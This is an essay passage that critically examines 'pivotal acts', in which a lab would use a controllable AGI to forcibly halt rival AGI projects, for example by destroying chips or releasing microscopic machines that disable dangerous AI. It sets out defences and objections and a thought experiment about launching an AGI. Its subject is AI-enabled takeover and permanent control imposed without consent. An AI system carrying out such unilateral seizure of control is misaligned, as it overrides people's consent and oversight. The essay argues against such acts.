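Defenders of pivotal acts reply that the work would still be coercive if it were shared, because someone would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about a country that refused to allow it. They add that talk of destroying chips at least makes the use of force obvious, while a vaguer plan may hide just as much of it.

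Another answer is that a policy that causes a disaster is different from a policy that is followed by one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators held back tests that might have been faulty. This reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but it left people unable to find out whether they were infected. Similarly, a lab that refuses to use force avoids causing the harm that force would do, but another lab's AGI may kill everyone a year later.

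This is the strongest part of the defence, and the choice of baseline matters here too. If a lab stands aside and a catastrophe follows, the lab has not caused it on a historical account, but on a counterfactual account everyone may be worse off than if the lab had acted. Still, the argument supports force only if the lab's AGI is under control, the other projects would be fatal, and no less violent method would work. A lab that had just won a race would have a strong incentive to believe all three. And if five labs could each carry out a pivotal act, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one did would again be 41%.

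Defenders also accept that a few people should not decide humanity's long-term future. Some say a lab should remove only the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions back to a fairer process. That would be much better than permanent rule by a company. But the lab would still decide when the danger had passed and which process was fair, and other people would have to trust it to give up its power.

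In a thought experiment from the essay on AGI and aggression, someone is about to press a button that will release a controllable AGI and transform the world. First, each of the eight billion people alive visits the person at the button, is told what will happen, and is given a gun. They can prevent the launch only by shooting that person, and nobody will be punished for it. The author guesses that the person would be dead before the hundredth visitor had left.

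This is a guess, and it proves less than it seems to. If any one of eight billion people could stop a project, somebody almost certainly would, however good it was, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. One of those people would probably also shoot someone who was about to ban AGI forever. The author argues more convincingly that many people would rather fight than live under a power they had not chosen, even a well-meaning one. A government that expected a foreign lab to take control of the world might attack it first.

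The author also imagines a milder pivotal act, in which an AGI spreads microscopic machines that disable any dangerous AI and do nothing else. People might hardly notice the machines, but one party would still have placed everyone under a permanent system of control without asking. People also could not check for themselves that the machines would never do anything more.

If someone destroyed the world's advanced chips to stop other AGI projects, the owners of those projects might have less to complain about than everyone else. If they were exposing people to grave danger without permission, they had no right to continue, just as a drunk driver has no right to keep the car keys. But disabling every car in a town to stop one drunk driver would also strand the ambulances, and destroying the chips would similarly harm hospitals, businesses and researchers who had endangered nobody.

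Some defenders reply that an international moratorium would be a pivotal act too, if it worked. It would change the world's course, and it might need force against countries that refused to join. But states can negotiate the rules beforehand, publish them, and let courts or legislatures correct them. A lab acting alone would surprise the other projects and most governments.
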